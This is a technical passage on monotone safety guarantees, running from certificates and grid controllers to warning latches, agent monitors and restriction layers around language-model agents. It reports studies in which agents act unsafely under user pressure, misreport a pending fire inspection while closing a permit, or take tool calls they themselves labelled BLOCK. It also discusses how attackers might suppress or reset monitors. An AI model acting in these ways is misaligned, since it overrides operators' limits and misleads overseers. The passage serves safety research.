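A Max-Monotone Network represents B. It is Sill's min-max network with two additions: a branch that takes the largest of all the state variables, and a small monotone network that processes each branch's maximum before the final minimum. Training penalises every corner that violates a condition. If the total penalty reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate, but it may never reach zero. The theorem does not guarantee that it will, because the B in its proof jumps from 0 to 1, and the approximation result for these networks covers only continuous functions with bounded slopes.

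The paper also proves that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with the number of state variables, n. This assumes a number of boxes that does not depend on n, fixed limits on training, and a particular way of shrinking the boxes. Under these assumptions, the proof gives a stronger limit that does not depend on n. The benchmarks don't meet the first assumption, because their unsafe sets have the form "at least one of the n variables is too high", which takes at least n boxes to cover. The reported sample counts still grow linearly, and all equal n + 3K + 1.

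| System | State variables | K | Samples | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 |
| Ribosomes moving along a gene transcript | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | about 14,100 |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 2 | 9,007 | 396 |
| Oscillators, connected like a European power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 |

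On all five systems, one earlier method did not converge within 12 hours and another ran out of memory. Neither uses monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures how much knowing the order helps.

### How hard the benchmarks were

At least two of these systems are much easier than their size suggests, because they can be proved safe using a single state z. The oscillators start with phases of at most π/16, and a phase above π/8 is unsafe. They affect one another only when their phases differ. Whether there are two oscillators or 13,659, the state z in which every phase is π/16 does not change when the controller does nothing, so no run that starts below z can rise above it.

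The motorway starts with at most 5 vehicles per segment, at most 7.5 enter per unit of time, and more than 40 in a segment is unsafe. Let z have 10 vehicles in every segment. By the model's formula, the flow out of each segment is 15(1 − e^(−0.7)), or about 7.55. This exceeds the highest inflow, so the first segment empties slightly, and every other segment receives as much as it passes on. So no segment can ever exceed 10 vehicles. One simulator query would have confirmed this, compared with 151,001 samples. The same argument works with 18 vehicles per segment in the two-segment version that took 103,000 boxes.

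A designer should therefore look for such a z first, for instance by running the simulator from the highest starting state with the highest input and testing a state slightly above the one where the simulation settles. Learned certificates are worth the effort when this search fails, as it does for the two tanks that swap contents.

The easy benchmarks also make it hard to judge the network design. With the same training procedure and a 12-hour limit, the Max-Monotone Network succeeded on the motorway and population benchmarks, while an ordinary network with non-negative weights and a classical min-max network failed on both. But in both benchmarks a state is unsafe when its largest variable is too high, and the Max-Monotone Network's added branch computes that variable.

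All these results rest on three assumptions. Someone must already know that the system is monotone, since queries can refute monotonicity but no finite number of them can prove it. The simulator must accept any state and match the real system, because the certificate is a proof about the simulator. Finally, the unsafe set must be upper-closed, which rules out the railway crossing and a room that can be either too hot or too cold.

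### Embedding other systems

Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can become part of a larger monotone one. This is true, but monotonicity of the larger system is a weaker guarantee than monotonicity of the original.

The construction replaces each state variable with a lower bound and an upper bound. It updates a variable's upper bound using the upper bounds of the variables that push it up and the lower bounds of those that push it down. It does the reverse for lower bounds. Widening the bounds now can only widen them later, so the new system is monotone if wider counts as worse. Every unsafe set also becomes upper-closed, because a box of states that touches the unsafe set still touches it after widening. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points out that one simulation of this larger system gives a box containing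 every state that the original could reach.

The method doubles the number of variables. A more serious drawback is that the box may contain many states that the original system could never reach. *Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (2020) contrasts this with truly monotone systems, for which the same kind of calculation gives the tightest possible box. For example, suppose each step rotates a point in the plane by 45 degrees about the origin. After eight steps every point is back where it started, but the bounds are 16 times as wide. They grow by a factor of √2 at each step because the largest possible value of each coordinate combines extremes of both old coordinates. *Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) adds that the bounds may leave the set of possible states even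 when the original system never does.

The exact theorem then applies to the bounds, not the original system. A certificate for the bounds still proves that the original system is safe, but a safe system may have no such certificate. The designer also has to know which variables raise or lower which others, and a simulator does not show this directly.

Changing the coordinates can tighten the bounds. Another option is to split a non-monotone system into monotone parts, as in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*. Each part gets its own certificate, and a condition on the known connections between the parts determines whether the certificates together prove the whole system safe.

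### Monotone controllers for power networks

In electricity grids, monotonicity helps to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target after a disturbance. The generators in a North American grid should all turn at a speed corresponding to 60 hertz. When the frequency drops, controllers add power, and engineers would like to use a learned rule for how much to add instead of a fixed proportion.

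A simplified grid with one generator shows why the learned function should be increasing. Let e be the shortfall in frequency and p(e) the extra power, and suppose e shrinks at the rate p(e). Then e²/2, which measures the distance from the target, changes at the rate −e·p(e). If p(0) = 0 and p is strictly increasing, e and p(e) always have the same sign, so the distance shrinks until e is zero. If p(e) were negative for some positive e, the generator would push the frequency further from its target there.

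Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2022) extend this argument to whole networks in *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems*. Each controller is the sum of two learned increasing functions, one of the current error and one of the accumulated error. They prove that every generator converges to the target if a suitable resting state exists and each generator is passive, which roughly means it cannot release more energy than it received. In experiments on power grids and on lines of vehicles that must match speeds, these controllers reduced the cost of recovering from a disturbance by at least 30 per cent compared with the best linear controllers. Neural networks without the constraint often made the system unstable. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) also uses strictly increasing ReLU networks, trained on simulated runs of the whole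 grid.

If a controller acts in separate steps, an increasing or decreasing response is not enough, because it can overshoot like the tank's policy. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, study controllers that lower their reactive power, which supports the voltage, as the voltage rises. At each step a controller moves a fraction ε of the way towards its new setting. The proof of stability requires ε to be below both 1 and

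2 / (1 + L²X²),

where L is the steepest slope of the controllers' response and X measures how strongly reactive power affects voltage. With L = 3 and X = 1, the limit is 0.2. In a one-controller example with these values and no limits on power, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 4ε. At ε = 0.2 the error shrinks to a fifth, but at ε = 0.6 it changes sign and grows by 40 per cent.

The proof uses a simplified linear model of the grid, so for the real grid it guarantees a return to the target only after small enough disturbances. "Monotone" also has a different meaning here. Yuan and colleagues multiply each controller's change in output by the change in its own voltage and require the sum over the whole network to be zero or less. With one controller, this means that output can't rise when voltage rises. With several, one controller may respond in the wrong direction if the others make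 up for it, which would violate the definition of a directional guarantee.

### Warnings with memory

Time also matters for the warning signal itself. If a detector raises an alarm once and then goes quiet, a policy that uses only the latest reading relaxes immediately. The simplest remedy is to latch the warning by keeping the highest reading so far:

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, wₜ).

Raising any past or present reading never lowers mₜ, so a policy that is monotone in mₜ is also monotone in the whole history of the warning. An attacker therefore gains nothing by suppressing the detector after it has raised the alarm.

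The drawback of a latch is that a false alarm never clears. If one reading in 1,000 is a false alarm, the latch has a 63 per cent chance of being stuck after 1,000 readings and 99 per cent after 5,000. A policy that is permanently cautious is no longer responding to any particular danger, and its operators will probably disable it.

One alternative is to let the memory fade. Tan combines the running maximum with a decaying total,

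eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + g(wₜ),

where g is a learned function that never decreases and α is between 0 and 1. Both memories are monotone in every reading, by induction, and a monotone network computes the score from them. With α = 0.9, a reading's contribution to eₜ falls to about a tenth after 22 steps. The running maximum still lasts forever, so a designer who wants every false alarm to fade has to leave it out or replace it with the maximum over a recent window. With a window of 100 readings and the same rate of false alarms, the alarm would be on for about 10 per cent of the time without any real danger.

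On synthetic data, a single learned decaying memory ranked histories almost exactly as decaying averages, plain sums and counts of high readings do, with rank correlations above 0.996. The correlations were lower for the longest unbroken run of high readings (0.924), the lowest reading (0.829) and a summary of only the early readings (0.628). Adding the missing statistic as an extra monotone input solved the problem in all three cases.

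Some natural summaries are not monotone. Trends are one example, and Tan excludes them. If the readings are 0 and then 5, the warning has risen by 5. If both readings were 5, the history would contain more warning but no rise, so a policy that reacts to rises would be less cautious.

A latched warning can still mislead if the next step in the calculation is not monotone. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tracks language-model agents by latching the most sensitive data an agent has accessed and the most powerful type of tool it has used. Fixed rules then assign the agent one of five risk levels, based on these two values and whether its actions can be undone. The highest level is a violation. From 285 recorded runs, the paper estimates how likely an agent at each level is to commit a violation within five steps. The estimate is 46.3 per cent at the "mild" level but only 29.5 per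 cent at the "critical" level, two levels higher. A monitor that used these estimates would become less cautious when an agent moved from "mild" to "critical".

This is Simpson's paradox again. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation, while critical states came from every kind of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that higher levels did mean higher risk within each kind of task, and their monitor uses a separate risk estimate for each kind.

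Their model also predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation if it runs unsupervised forever. They attribute this to latching, but latching only prevents the recorded exposure from falling. The prediction also requires some chance of further escalation at every level. Real tasks end, and only 3 to 4 per cent of the runs on system administration and debugging contained a violation.

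### Resetting a latch safely

A reset lowers caution, so it needs its own rule. Suppose a reading of 3 sets the latch, and any reading of 5 or more triggers an automatic restart that clears it. An attacker who has caused a 3 can then cause a 5 to clear the latch, so the higher warning reading makes the policy less cautious.

The latch stays monotone if a stronger warning can never cause a reset that a weaker one would not. "Clear after 100 consecutive readings below 0.2" meets this condition, because raising a reading can only delay the reset. The reset should also set the latch to the current reading rather than zero, so it cannot erase a warning that arrives at the same moment. An attacker can still wait for 100 quiet readings, or suppress the detector for that long. If that is a realistic threat, missing readings must not count as quiet, and a person should authorise the reset using evidence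 that the attacker cannot alter.

That person also has to know what set the latch. If it was a faulty sensor, replacing the sensor removes the reason for caution. If it was an agent reading a password, the agent can still reveal the password after the latch is cleared. The reset is safe only after someone has changed the password or started a new agent without access to the old one's data.

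## Warnings inside a language model

In the systems described so far, the warning was a number that the policy received through a separate input. A language-model agent usually receives its warnings as text. For example, an operator writes in the prompt that the agent must not delete customer records, and the model processes those words together with the task, the retrieved documents and the user's messages. Researchers can still test whether changing only the warning makes the agent more cautious, but nobody has proved that it always will.

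### What agents do when warned

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 simulated work tasks, such as closing a building permit or publishing a contract. In each task, a second model played a user who pressed the agent for up to four turns to do something unsafe. Every agent did every task twice, with a different prompt each time. One prompt told the agent that it was trusted to work independently within its normal duties. The other told it that actions outside those duties were strictly prohibited and that it had to watch for the risks of its own actions. Across both prompts, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 47.1 per cent of runs.

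The warning prompt lowered that share for most models and most kinds of risk. It helped noticeably where an agent might exceed its authority, pursue the wrong goal or misread a request. For most models it helped much less where the risk came from misleading information, manipulation or the length of the task. The two Claude models were unsafe in under 10 per cent of runs overall, so they had little room for improvement. The warning may have raised the share for some models or kinds of risk, and even one such case would matter more to a directional guarantee than the average does.

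One run suggests why a warning may not help against misleading information. An agent checked a building permit's records, which showed that a fire inspection was still pending. It then reported finding no blocking discrepancy and closed the permit. A reminder to stay within its duties probably does little to restrain an agent that treats the closure as routine.

The comparison has no neutral prompt, so the difference may come partly from telling the agent that it is trusted. The simulated user also adapts to the agent's actions, so the two runs can contain different messages after the first turn. The test therefore compares the outcomes of whole conversations, not two decisions with the same x.

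In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents 144 tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. They compared three prompts. The neutral prompt did not mention quitting, the second allowed the agent to quit, and the third required it to quit whenever it could not rule out harm or needed more information. Another model scored safety from 0 to 3. Compared with the neutral prompt, the third prompt raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. The table shows six of the twelve configurations.

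| Model | Safety, neutral prompt | Safety, may quit | Safety, must quit if unsure | Tasks quit under the strictest prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.008 | 1.460 | 2.223 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.783 | 1.752 | 2.113 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.877 | 0.871 | 1.240 | 28.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.486 | 0.617 | 0.602 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.438 | 0.403 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.0 |

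Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that scored lower with the strictest prompt than with none. It never quit a task, so the instruction had no visible sign of its intended effect. Across all twelve configurations, moving to the next stricter prompt lowered the safety score in 5 of 24 cases. None of these drops exceeded 0.06, so they could easily be chance. Still, the averages show that a safety instruction can help one model a great deal and another not at all.

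### Finer steps and stated risks

Those experiments compared two or three prompts. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) includes a test with finer steps, in which a model estimates a probability from evidence at four strengths. The estimate should keep moving in the same direction as the evidence gets stronger. The test includes 72 comparisons between neighbouring strengths in each language.

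Cho and Koshiyama report reversals in 27 to 47 per cent of comparisons. In English, the five models they tested ranged from 27.8 per cent for Mistral Large to 33.3 per cent for Gemini Flash 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate, 47 per cent, was for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese. Random guessing would reverse about half of the comparisons. At a rate of one third, on average one of the three steps in each series goes the wrong way.

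The same models rarely broke the simpler rule that two events together cannot be more probable than either alone, doing so in 0 to 10 per cent of cases in English. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects such one-step errors more readily than inconsistency across a series of related questions. Larger differences in evidence also shifted the estimates in the expected direction on average. Adding one favourable sentence to a scenario raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 percentage points, and adding one unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10.

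Warning a model about its bias had a weak effect. GPT-5.4's estimates of success and failure for the same scenario added up to about 110 per cent on average, which the benchmark counts as optimism. A warning about optimism bias lowered its average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0, about a third of the reduction needed to remove the bias.

These tests measure stated probabilities, which may not predict what a model recommends. In a pilot with ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama also asked seven models how strongly they would recommend acting and how strongly they would recommend not acting. Six leaned towards caution, although all seven gave optimistic probabilities. A designer therefore has to test the output that determines the agent's action.

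*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that by stating the risk as a number. Six models from 2024 answered multiple-choice questions and could refuse any of them for a score of zero. In the harshest version, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6 to 42 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a pure gamble at the same stakes, the models refused 93 to 99 per cent of the time. The models could weigh the stakes when that was the whole task, but mostly failed to do so while answering a question.

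In a milder version, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one cost L points. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 4, the model should answer only if p exceeds 0.8, and with L = 8, only if p exceeds about 0.89. Asking for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate calls brought the models closer to this rule. With L = 8 on GPQA, this raised the average score from −3.47 to −1.31, which is still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored.

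Ordinary code can apply the final rule instead. It prompts the model for an answer and a value of p without revealing L, then compares p with the threshold. For a given p, raising L can only turn an answer into a refusal, so the decision is monotone in L even if the model's confidence is badly wrong. If the model had access to L, its reported confidence could rise with the penalty, and the guarantee would fail.

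### How to run a directional test

A buyer can run a directional test on any agent, including one whose weights are secret. The buyer writes several warnings of clearly increasing strength, starting with no warning, and places each in the same prompt. The user's messages and the tools' results must also stay the same, which is simplest to ensure by comparing only the agent's next action.

Most agents choose their words partly at random, so a warning can appear to make an agent less cautious by chance. Suppose an agent acts unsafely half the time, with or without a warning. If a tester runs each scenario once without the warning and once with it, about a quarter of the scenarios will look like reversals, with a safe action in the first run and an unsafe one in the second. The tester therefore needs many runs of each prompt. Comparing two batches of runs with the same prompt shows how large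 a difference chance alone can produce.

The tester should then look for reversals in each scenario, because an average can improve while some scenarios get worse. If 300 scenarios drawn at random contain no reversal, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such scenarios would have one. This bound applies only to ordinary use, because an attacker will search for scenarios that fail.

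### Text has no agreed order of warning

A proof would first need a definition of when one text carries more warning than another. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) gives some clear cases. A request to explain a process safely and without actionable steps is stricter than a plain request to explain it. A statement that a medicine has severe side effects and requires supervision is stronger than one that says only that it has side effects.

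Most pairs of warnings are harder to rank by strength. "Do not delete files unless the disk is full" contains every word of "do not delete files" but forbids less. People may also disagree about whether "this command is risky" is a stronger warning than "a colleague lost data this way".

Treating every added sentence as more warning does not work either, because the sentence may be an explanation that the alarm was false. A policy that had to become more cautious with every addition could never become less cautious after such an explanation, just as some malware detectors ignore all evidence that a file is harmless.

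An operator can avoid the problem by fixing the wording in advance. For example, the operator could write four warnings, numbered 0 to 3, and have the system always insert one of them at the same place in the prompt. The warning is then a number again, so the guarantee has a precise meaning. For every possible prompt, raising the warning level must never make the action less cautious. But "every possible prompt" includes every document and message the agent might ever receive, and the solvers that certify small networks are far from able to check a language model over all those inputs.

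For a single decision, software can use the upper envelope described earlier to enforce the order without a proof about the model. At level 2, for example, it takes the most cautious of the actions that the model proposes at levels 0, 1 and 2. This works even if the model chooses at random, because moving to level 3 adds a fourth run, which can replace the chosen action only with a more cautious one. The policy therefore satisfies first-order stochastic dominance.

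The method requires extra computation and makes the agent refuse more often. If the model refuses a harmless request 10 per cent of the time at every level, the combined policy refuses it 34 per cent of the time at level 3. The order holds only for a single decision, because different actions lead to different prompts at the next step.

### Attention can dilute a warning

The structure of language models adds another obstacle. Nearly all of them are transformers, which split text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and process them in layers. An attention layer lets each token collect information from others. It gives every token a score s and a value v, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. With two tokens, this is

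(e^(s₁)v₁ + e^(s₂)v₂) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)).

Values in a real model are long lists of numbers, but one number is enough to show the problem. Suppose the first token is part of a strict prohibition and has a caution value of 1, and the second is part of a mild reminder and has a caution value of 0.5. If their attention scores are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.94. If the second token's score rises to 2, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 0.75, because the layer has shifted weight from the prohibition to the reminder.

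In general, raising the score of one token changes the output at the rate

(weight of that token) × (its value − current output).

The output therefore falls whenever the token that gains attention is less cautious than the current average.

Even if a stronger warning also raises the value, the output can become less cautious. If the reminder becomes firmer, its value might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 while its score rises from 0 to 2. The output would then fall from 0.94 to 0.8, even though both warnings are at least as strong as before. This happens because of averaging, as in some of the malware detectors.

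Several changes would make an attention layer monotone. If the attention weights depend only on x, and the warning affects only the values, the output is an average with fixed weights and cannot fall when a value rises. A stronger warning then gets no extra attention weight. Another option is to sum the terms without dividing by the total weight. If no value is negative, raising a score or a value can only raise the sum. In the example, the sum rises from 7.9 to 11.1 when the second score rises. However, the sum tends to grow with the length of the text, so a long harmless document could look alarming. Taking the maximum avoids that, but prevents one part of the text from cancelling another.

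Language needs such cancellation because the word "not" can reverse a sentence and a later message can withdraw an earlier alarm. A transformer that could not do this would be much less useful, which is a strong reason to leave attention unrestricted. Layer normalisation can also break the order. A language model writes one token at a time and processes its own earlier output, so if a stronger warning changes the first word of the reply, every later word depends on a different text.

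### Monotone layers in part of a transformer

Cooper and colleagues made only the feed-forward layers of a transformer monotone. These are small networks between the attention layers that process each token separately. Attention can introduce negation and context, and the monotone layers are then meant to refine the result without reversing it.

They write the internal state of a token as a list of numbers h. A fixed matrix A picks out a few directions in h that represent chosen meanings, such as the severity of a risk. A designer can find these directions by training simple classifiers on pairs of prompts that people have put in order. One state counts as at least as strong as another if none of the numbers in Ah is lower. The new layer computes

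F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a network with non-negative weights and A⁺ is a matrix chosen so that AA⁺ is the identity. Multiplying by A gives

AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).

Both terms on the right rise with Ah, so the layer preserves the order. The guarantee covers only one layer and the chosen directions. The next attention layer can use any part of the state and lower Ah again. Cooper and colleagues state that they do not claim monotonicity for the whole transformer, and they provide no formal certificate of robustness.

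They tested the idea on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which they trained to summarise news articles. An attack called HotFlip could replace up to five tokens in an article, using the gradient to estimate which replacements would most increase the model's error. An attack counted as successful if it made the result more than 10 per cent worse. ROUGE-L in the table measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

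| Model | Successful attacks on 100 articles (%) | Average damage (%) | ROUGE-L on 200 articles without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 69 | 21.3 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 63 | 16.2 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 19 | 5.2 | 24.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuned models. Attacks succeeded about a third as often against the monotone model, while its ROUGE-L score was only 0.8 points lower. The confidence intervals for the two scores overlap widely, so the true drop could be smaller or larger.

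The paper describes success as a fall in ROUGE-L in its method section and as a rise in the model's error in its results. Under either definition, the tests measured the quality of summaries, not whether the model took a harmful action or responded properly to a stronger warning. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two other random seeds and got identical results, which suggests that the seed made no difference to the attack. They reused the same trained models, so the repetition does not show whether the benefit would remain after retraining.

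The paper's proposed explanation is that some units in the monotone layers reach a flat part of their activation and stop passing on gradients. ReLU is not flat for large inputs, so this explanation requires a different activation. More importantly, if gradients are weaker, an attack that relies on them may miss damaging replacements that still exist. A search that does not use gradients would be a better test. The paper's other attack searched for a short prefix that would harm the output for any article, but it raised the error by less than 1 per cent for all three models, which is too little to settle the question.

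### A correct judgment may not change the action

Some designers hope that an agent will act safely if it can recognise an unsafe action. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, tested whether this holds in three open-weight models. They used the same scenario for two tasks, labelling a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK and choosing among several tool calls. The scenarios of interest contained a call that would work but that the stated policy prohibited.

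Qwen3-32B correctly labelled the call BLOCK but still preferred it to the alternatives in 16 of 60 scenarios that the researchers had kept out of training. Mistral Small did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

The models still had some of the relevant information when they chose an action. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect prohibited calls from a model's internal state while it was making the judgment, then applied the same classifier, unchanged, to its state while it was choosing an action. Given a prohibited call and a permitted call, each picked at random, the classifier rated the prohibited one as more likely to be prohibited between 76 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

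They next changed the internal state directly, which is called steering. For each model they found two directions, one in which a small change most strongly favours the label BLOCK and one in which it most strongly reduces the preference for the prohibited call. They added each direction, at the same strength, just before the model answered. The table shows the effect on the choice of action. A positive number means a weaker preference for the prohibited call. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt contained a ready-made judgment.

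| Model | Steering the judgment towards BLOCK | Steering the action directly | Judgment effect as a share of action effect (%) | Writing BLOCK instead of ALLOW in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1 | 0.132 |
| Gemma3-27B | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6 | 0.099 |
| Mistral Small | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0 | 0.152 |

Steering the judgment had at most 3.6 per cent of the effect of steering the action. At other steering strengths, this share stayed below 11 per cent in all three models. In Gemma, the small effect was in the wrong direction, as pushing the model towards the label BLOCK made it slightly more likely to take the prohibited action. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this effect in the main Gemma experiment did not include zero.

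The comparison favours steering the action directly, because Chen and colleagues chose the action direction for its effect on the quantity they measured. They also scored a fixed list of possible calls instead of letting an agent run. But the judgment direction strongly changed the judgment, so its weak effect on the action is still informative.

Writing the judgment in the prompt had a much larger effect, and a further experiment helps explain why. The researchers took the internal state from a scenario where the call was permitted and put it into the matching scenario where it was prohibited, or the reverse. They made 120 such swaps in each model, just before the model gave its judgment. In Mistral, 10 of the swaps reversed the label, and with the new label in its context, the model's preference among actions changed strongly. The other swaps had almost no effect on the action. The written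 label seems to influence what the model does next more than the internal state that produced it.

A designer who relies on an agent's self-criticism should therefore have the agent write down its judgment before it acts, and should check that the judgment changes the action. Even a written BLOCK only changes how likely the model is to make the call, whereas an external permission check can prevent it.

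### Refusal can still rise in order

In a different experiment, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied refusals in eight models and found a very regular response, which they report in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added a word associated with harm to a prompt, then replaced it with a neutral word of the same length, and compared the model's internal states just before it began to reply. For each model, they averaged the differences over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words to get a single direction.

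They then added this direction to the internal state without changing the prompt. One dose is the average shift that a harm-related word causes. At 1.5 doses, the refusal rate rose by 4 to 39 percentage points, depending on the model. Half that amount raised it by less, and a shift in the opposite direction lowered it. In every model, resampling the data gave a probability of at least 99 per cent that the refusal rate changed monotonically with the dose. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points.

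Words in the prompt produced a similar but less regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues ranked words by how far each moved the internal state in this direction, divided the ranking into eight groups, and added words from each group to new prompts. In every model, the highest group produced more refusals than the lowest. Even after averaging over at least 32 prompts, refusals rose in all seven comparisons between neighbouring groups for some models, but in only five for others.

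This result is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that an internal push towards BLOCK hardly changed the action, because the two experiments steered different things. Zhang and colleagues changed the state at the point where the model starts its reply, and measured whether that reply was a refusal. Refusing is the action in their experiment, so the result resembles direct steering of the action. Chen and colleagues also found that each direction strongly affected the output it was built for. The effect was weak only when they used the judgment direction to change which tool the model chose. A model can therefore refuse more often as the dose rises, while its judgment about a tool call has little influence on whether it makes the call.

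The outputs also differ. A refusal is a sentence declining a request, and an agent can write one and still call the tool. The refusal experiment did not test tool calls, so its orderly response may not carry over to them.

An operator could connect an external alarm to the dose, so that a stronger alarm adds more of the direction. This would give the model a numeric warning with a known order, and the results suggest that average refusals would rise with it. They do not guarantee this for individual prompts. The response was monotone on average and at the doses tested, but the model may refuse some prompts less often as the dose rises. The model would also refuse more harmless requests, because the direction responds to alarming words even when they are unrelated to what the user wants.

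## Restriction-only layers around an agent

Nobody can yet prove that a stronger warning in the prompt always makes an agent more cautious, but a designer can enforce the guarantee in ordinary software around the model. The model proposes an action, and the software decides whether to carry it out. If a warning can remove permissions in this software but never add any, the guarantee does not depend on the model's size, training or weights.

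### Capping what the model proposes

Number the agent's actions by how much power they use, for example 0 for asking the user, 1 for reading a file, 2 for editing one and 3 for deleting one. A lower number is more cautious. When the model proposes an action of power p(x), the layer carries out one of power

min(p(x), cap(w)),

where cap(w) never rises with the warning w. If w ≤ w′, then cap(w′) ≤ cap(w), so the minimum at w′ cannot exceed the minimum at w. The agent's action is therefore at least as cautious under the stronger warning. If the model chooses at random, the same argument applies to every proposal it might make, so the policy satisfies first-order stochastic dominance.

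Most real layers refuse a proposed action and do nothing. They don't substitute a weaker action because the proposal doesn't determine one. For example, a proposal to delete a file doesn't specify which edit to make instead. Refusing preserves the order of caution only if doing nothing is the most cautious choice, which it was not for the driverless cars that stopped in intersections.

The proof also requires the proposal to be the same at w and w′, so the model must not see w. Suppose the model does see w. Without a warning, the cap is 3 and the model proposes to read a file. A mild warning lowers the cap to 2 but also leads the model to propose deleting the file. The layer reduces the deletion to an edit, so the agent edits a file that it would only have read without the warning.

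The model may still see the evidence behind the warning. If a scanner flags an email, the model can read the email because it is part of x and is the same at both warning levels. The designer has to hide the scanner's output from the model, along with anything that reveals it, such as a list of available tools that gets shorter when the warning is on.

Refusals are harder to hide from the model. Suppose that without a warning the agent edits a file, which uses power 2, and then reports to the user, which uses power 0. A warning lowers the cap to 1, so the layer refuses the edit. The model responds by looking for another way to finish the task and opens a file of passwords, which uses power 1. The agent is then less cautious at the second step than it would have been without the warning, because it uses power 1 instead of 0. The layer could conceal the refusal only by falsely reporting that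 the edit had succeeded, and the model would then plan its next steps around an edit that never happened.

A weaker guarantee holds even if the model can see or infer the warning. The agent never uses more power than cap(w), a limit that never rises as the warning w gets stronger. A stronger warning can still change what the agent does within that limit. A buyer should ask which of the two guarantees a seller offers.

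### A ladder of interventions

A cap needs a rule that turns the warning into a restriction. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) uses a series of increasing thresholds. Its system observes a deployed AI system, assigns separate risk ratings between 0 and 1 to its data, hardware and model, and selects an intervention for each rating.

In an invented example, an assistant gives clinicians information about medicines and draws partly on a source of doubtful origin. CENTRY keeps the current settings for ratings up to 0.3. Between 0.3 and 0.90, it disables the doubtful source and requires an approved one. Above 0.90, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. A confident answer without citations gives the data a rating of 0.977, which triggers the strictest intervention.

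Banerjee and Raju prove that if a ladder orders its interventions by strength, a higher rating never selects a weaker one. They note that an unconstrained learned policy would lack this property. But the theorem covers one fixed ladder, and CENTRY keeps retraining its policy. If the top threshold moved from 0.90 to 0.95 while the rating rose from 0.92 to 0.94, the intervention would become weaker. The rating also comes from a learned model, so the theorem does not guarantee that more evidence of danger raises the rating.

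The example ladder has another gap: its lowest step keeps whatever settings are in force, so a higher rating could leave the agent less restricted than a lower one. If the two-source rule already applies, a rating of 0.2 leaves it in place, while a rating of 0.5 selects the middle intervention, which might lift it. To prevent this, each step should add to the existing restrictions, with a separate rule for removing them.

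### Weighing usefulness against estimated harm

A cap ignores how useful an action is. A designer can instead give each action a usefulness U(a) and an estimated harm Δ(a), and have the layer choose the action that maximises

U(a) − λΔ(a),

where the warning raises λ. The table shows three ways to deal with old files.

| Action | U | Δ | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
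| Delete | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | −8 |
| Archive | 7 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Ask the user | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The layer deletes the files at λ = 0, archives them at λ = 1 and asks the user at λ = 3. The estimated harm falls from 6 to 2 to 0.

To prove that it can never rise, let a be the choice at λ and a′ the choice at a larger λ′. Each action scores at least as high as the other at the λ where the layer chose it:

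U(a) − λΔ(a) ≥ U(a′) − λΔ(a′),

U(a′) − λ′Δ(a′) ≥ U(a) − λ′Δ(a).

Adding the two inequalities cancels every U and leaves

(λ′ − λ)(Δ(a) − Δ(a′)) ≥ 0.

Because λ′ is larger than λ, Δ(a′) cannot exceed Δ(a), however the layer breaks ties. If a warning rises without changing λ, the layer must break ties as it did before.

This rule also has increasing differences, because a less harmful action scores better relative to a more harmful one as λ grows. The operator can therefore disable an action at every warning level without breaking the guarantee, and a softmax version of the rule satisfies stochastic dominance.

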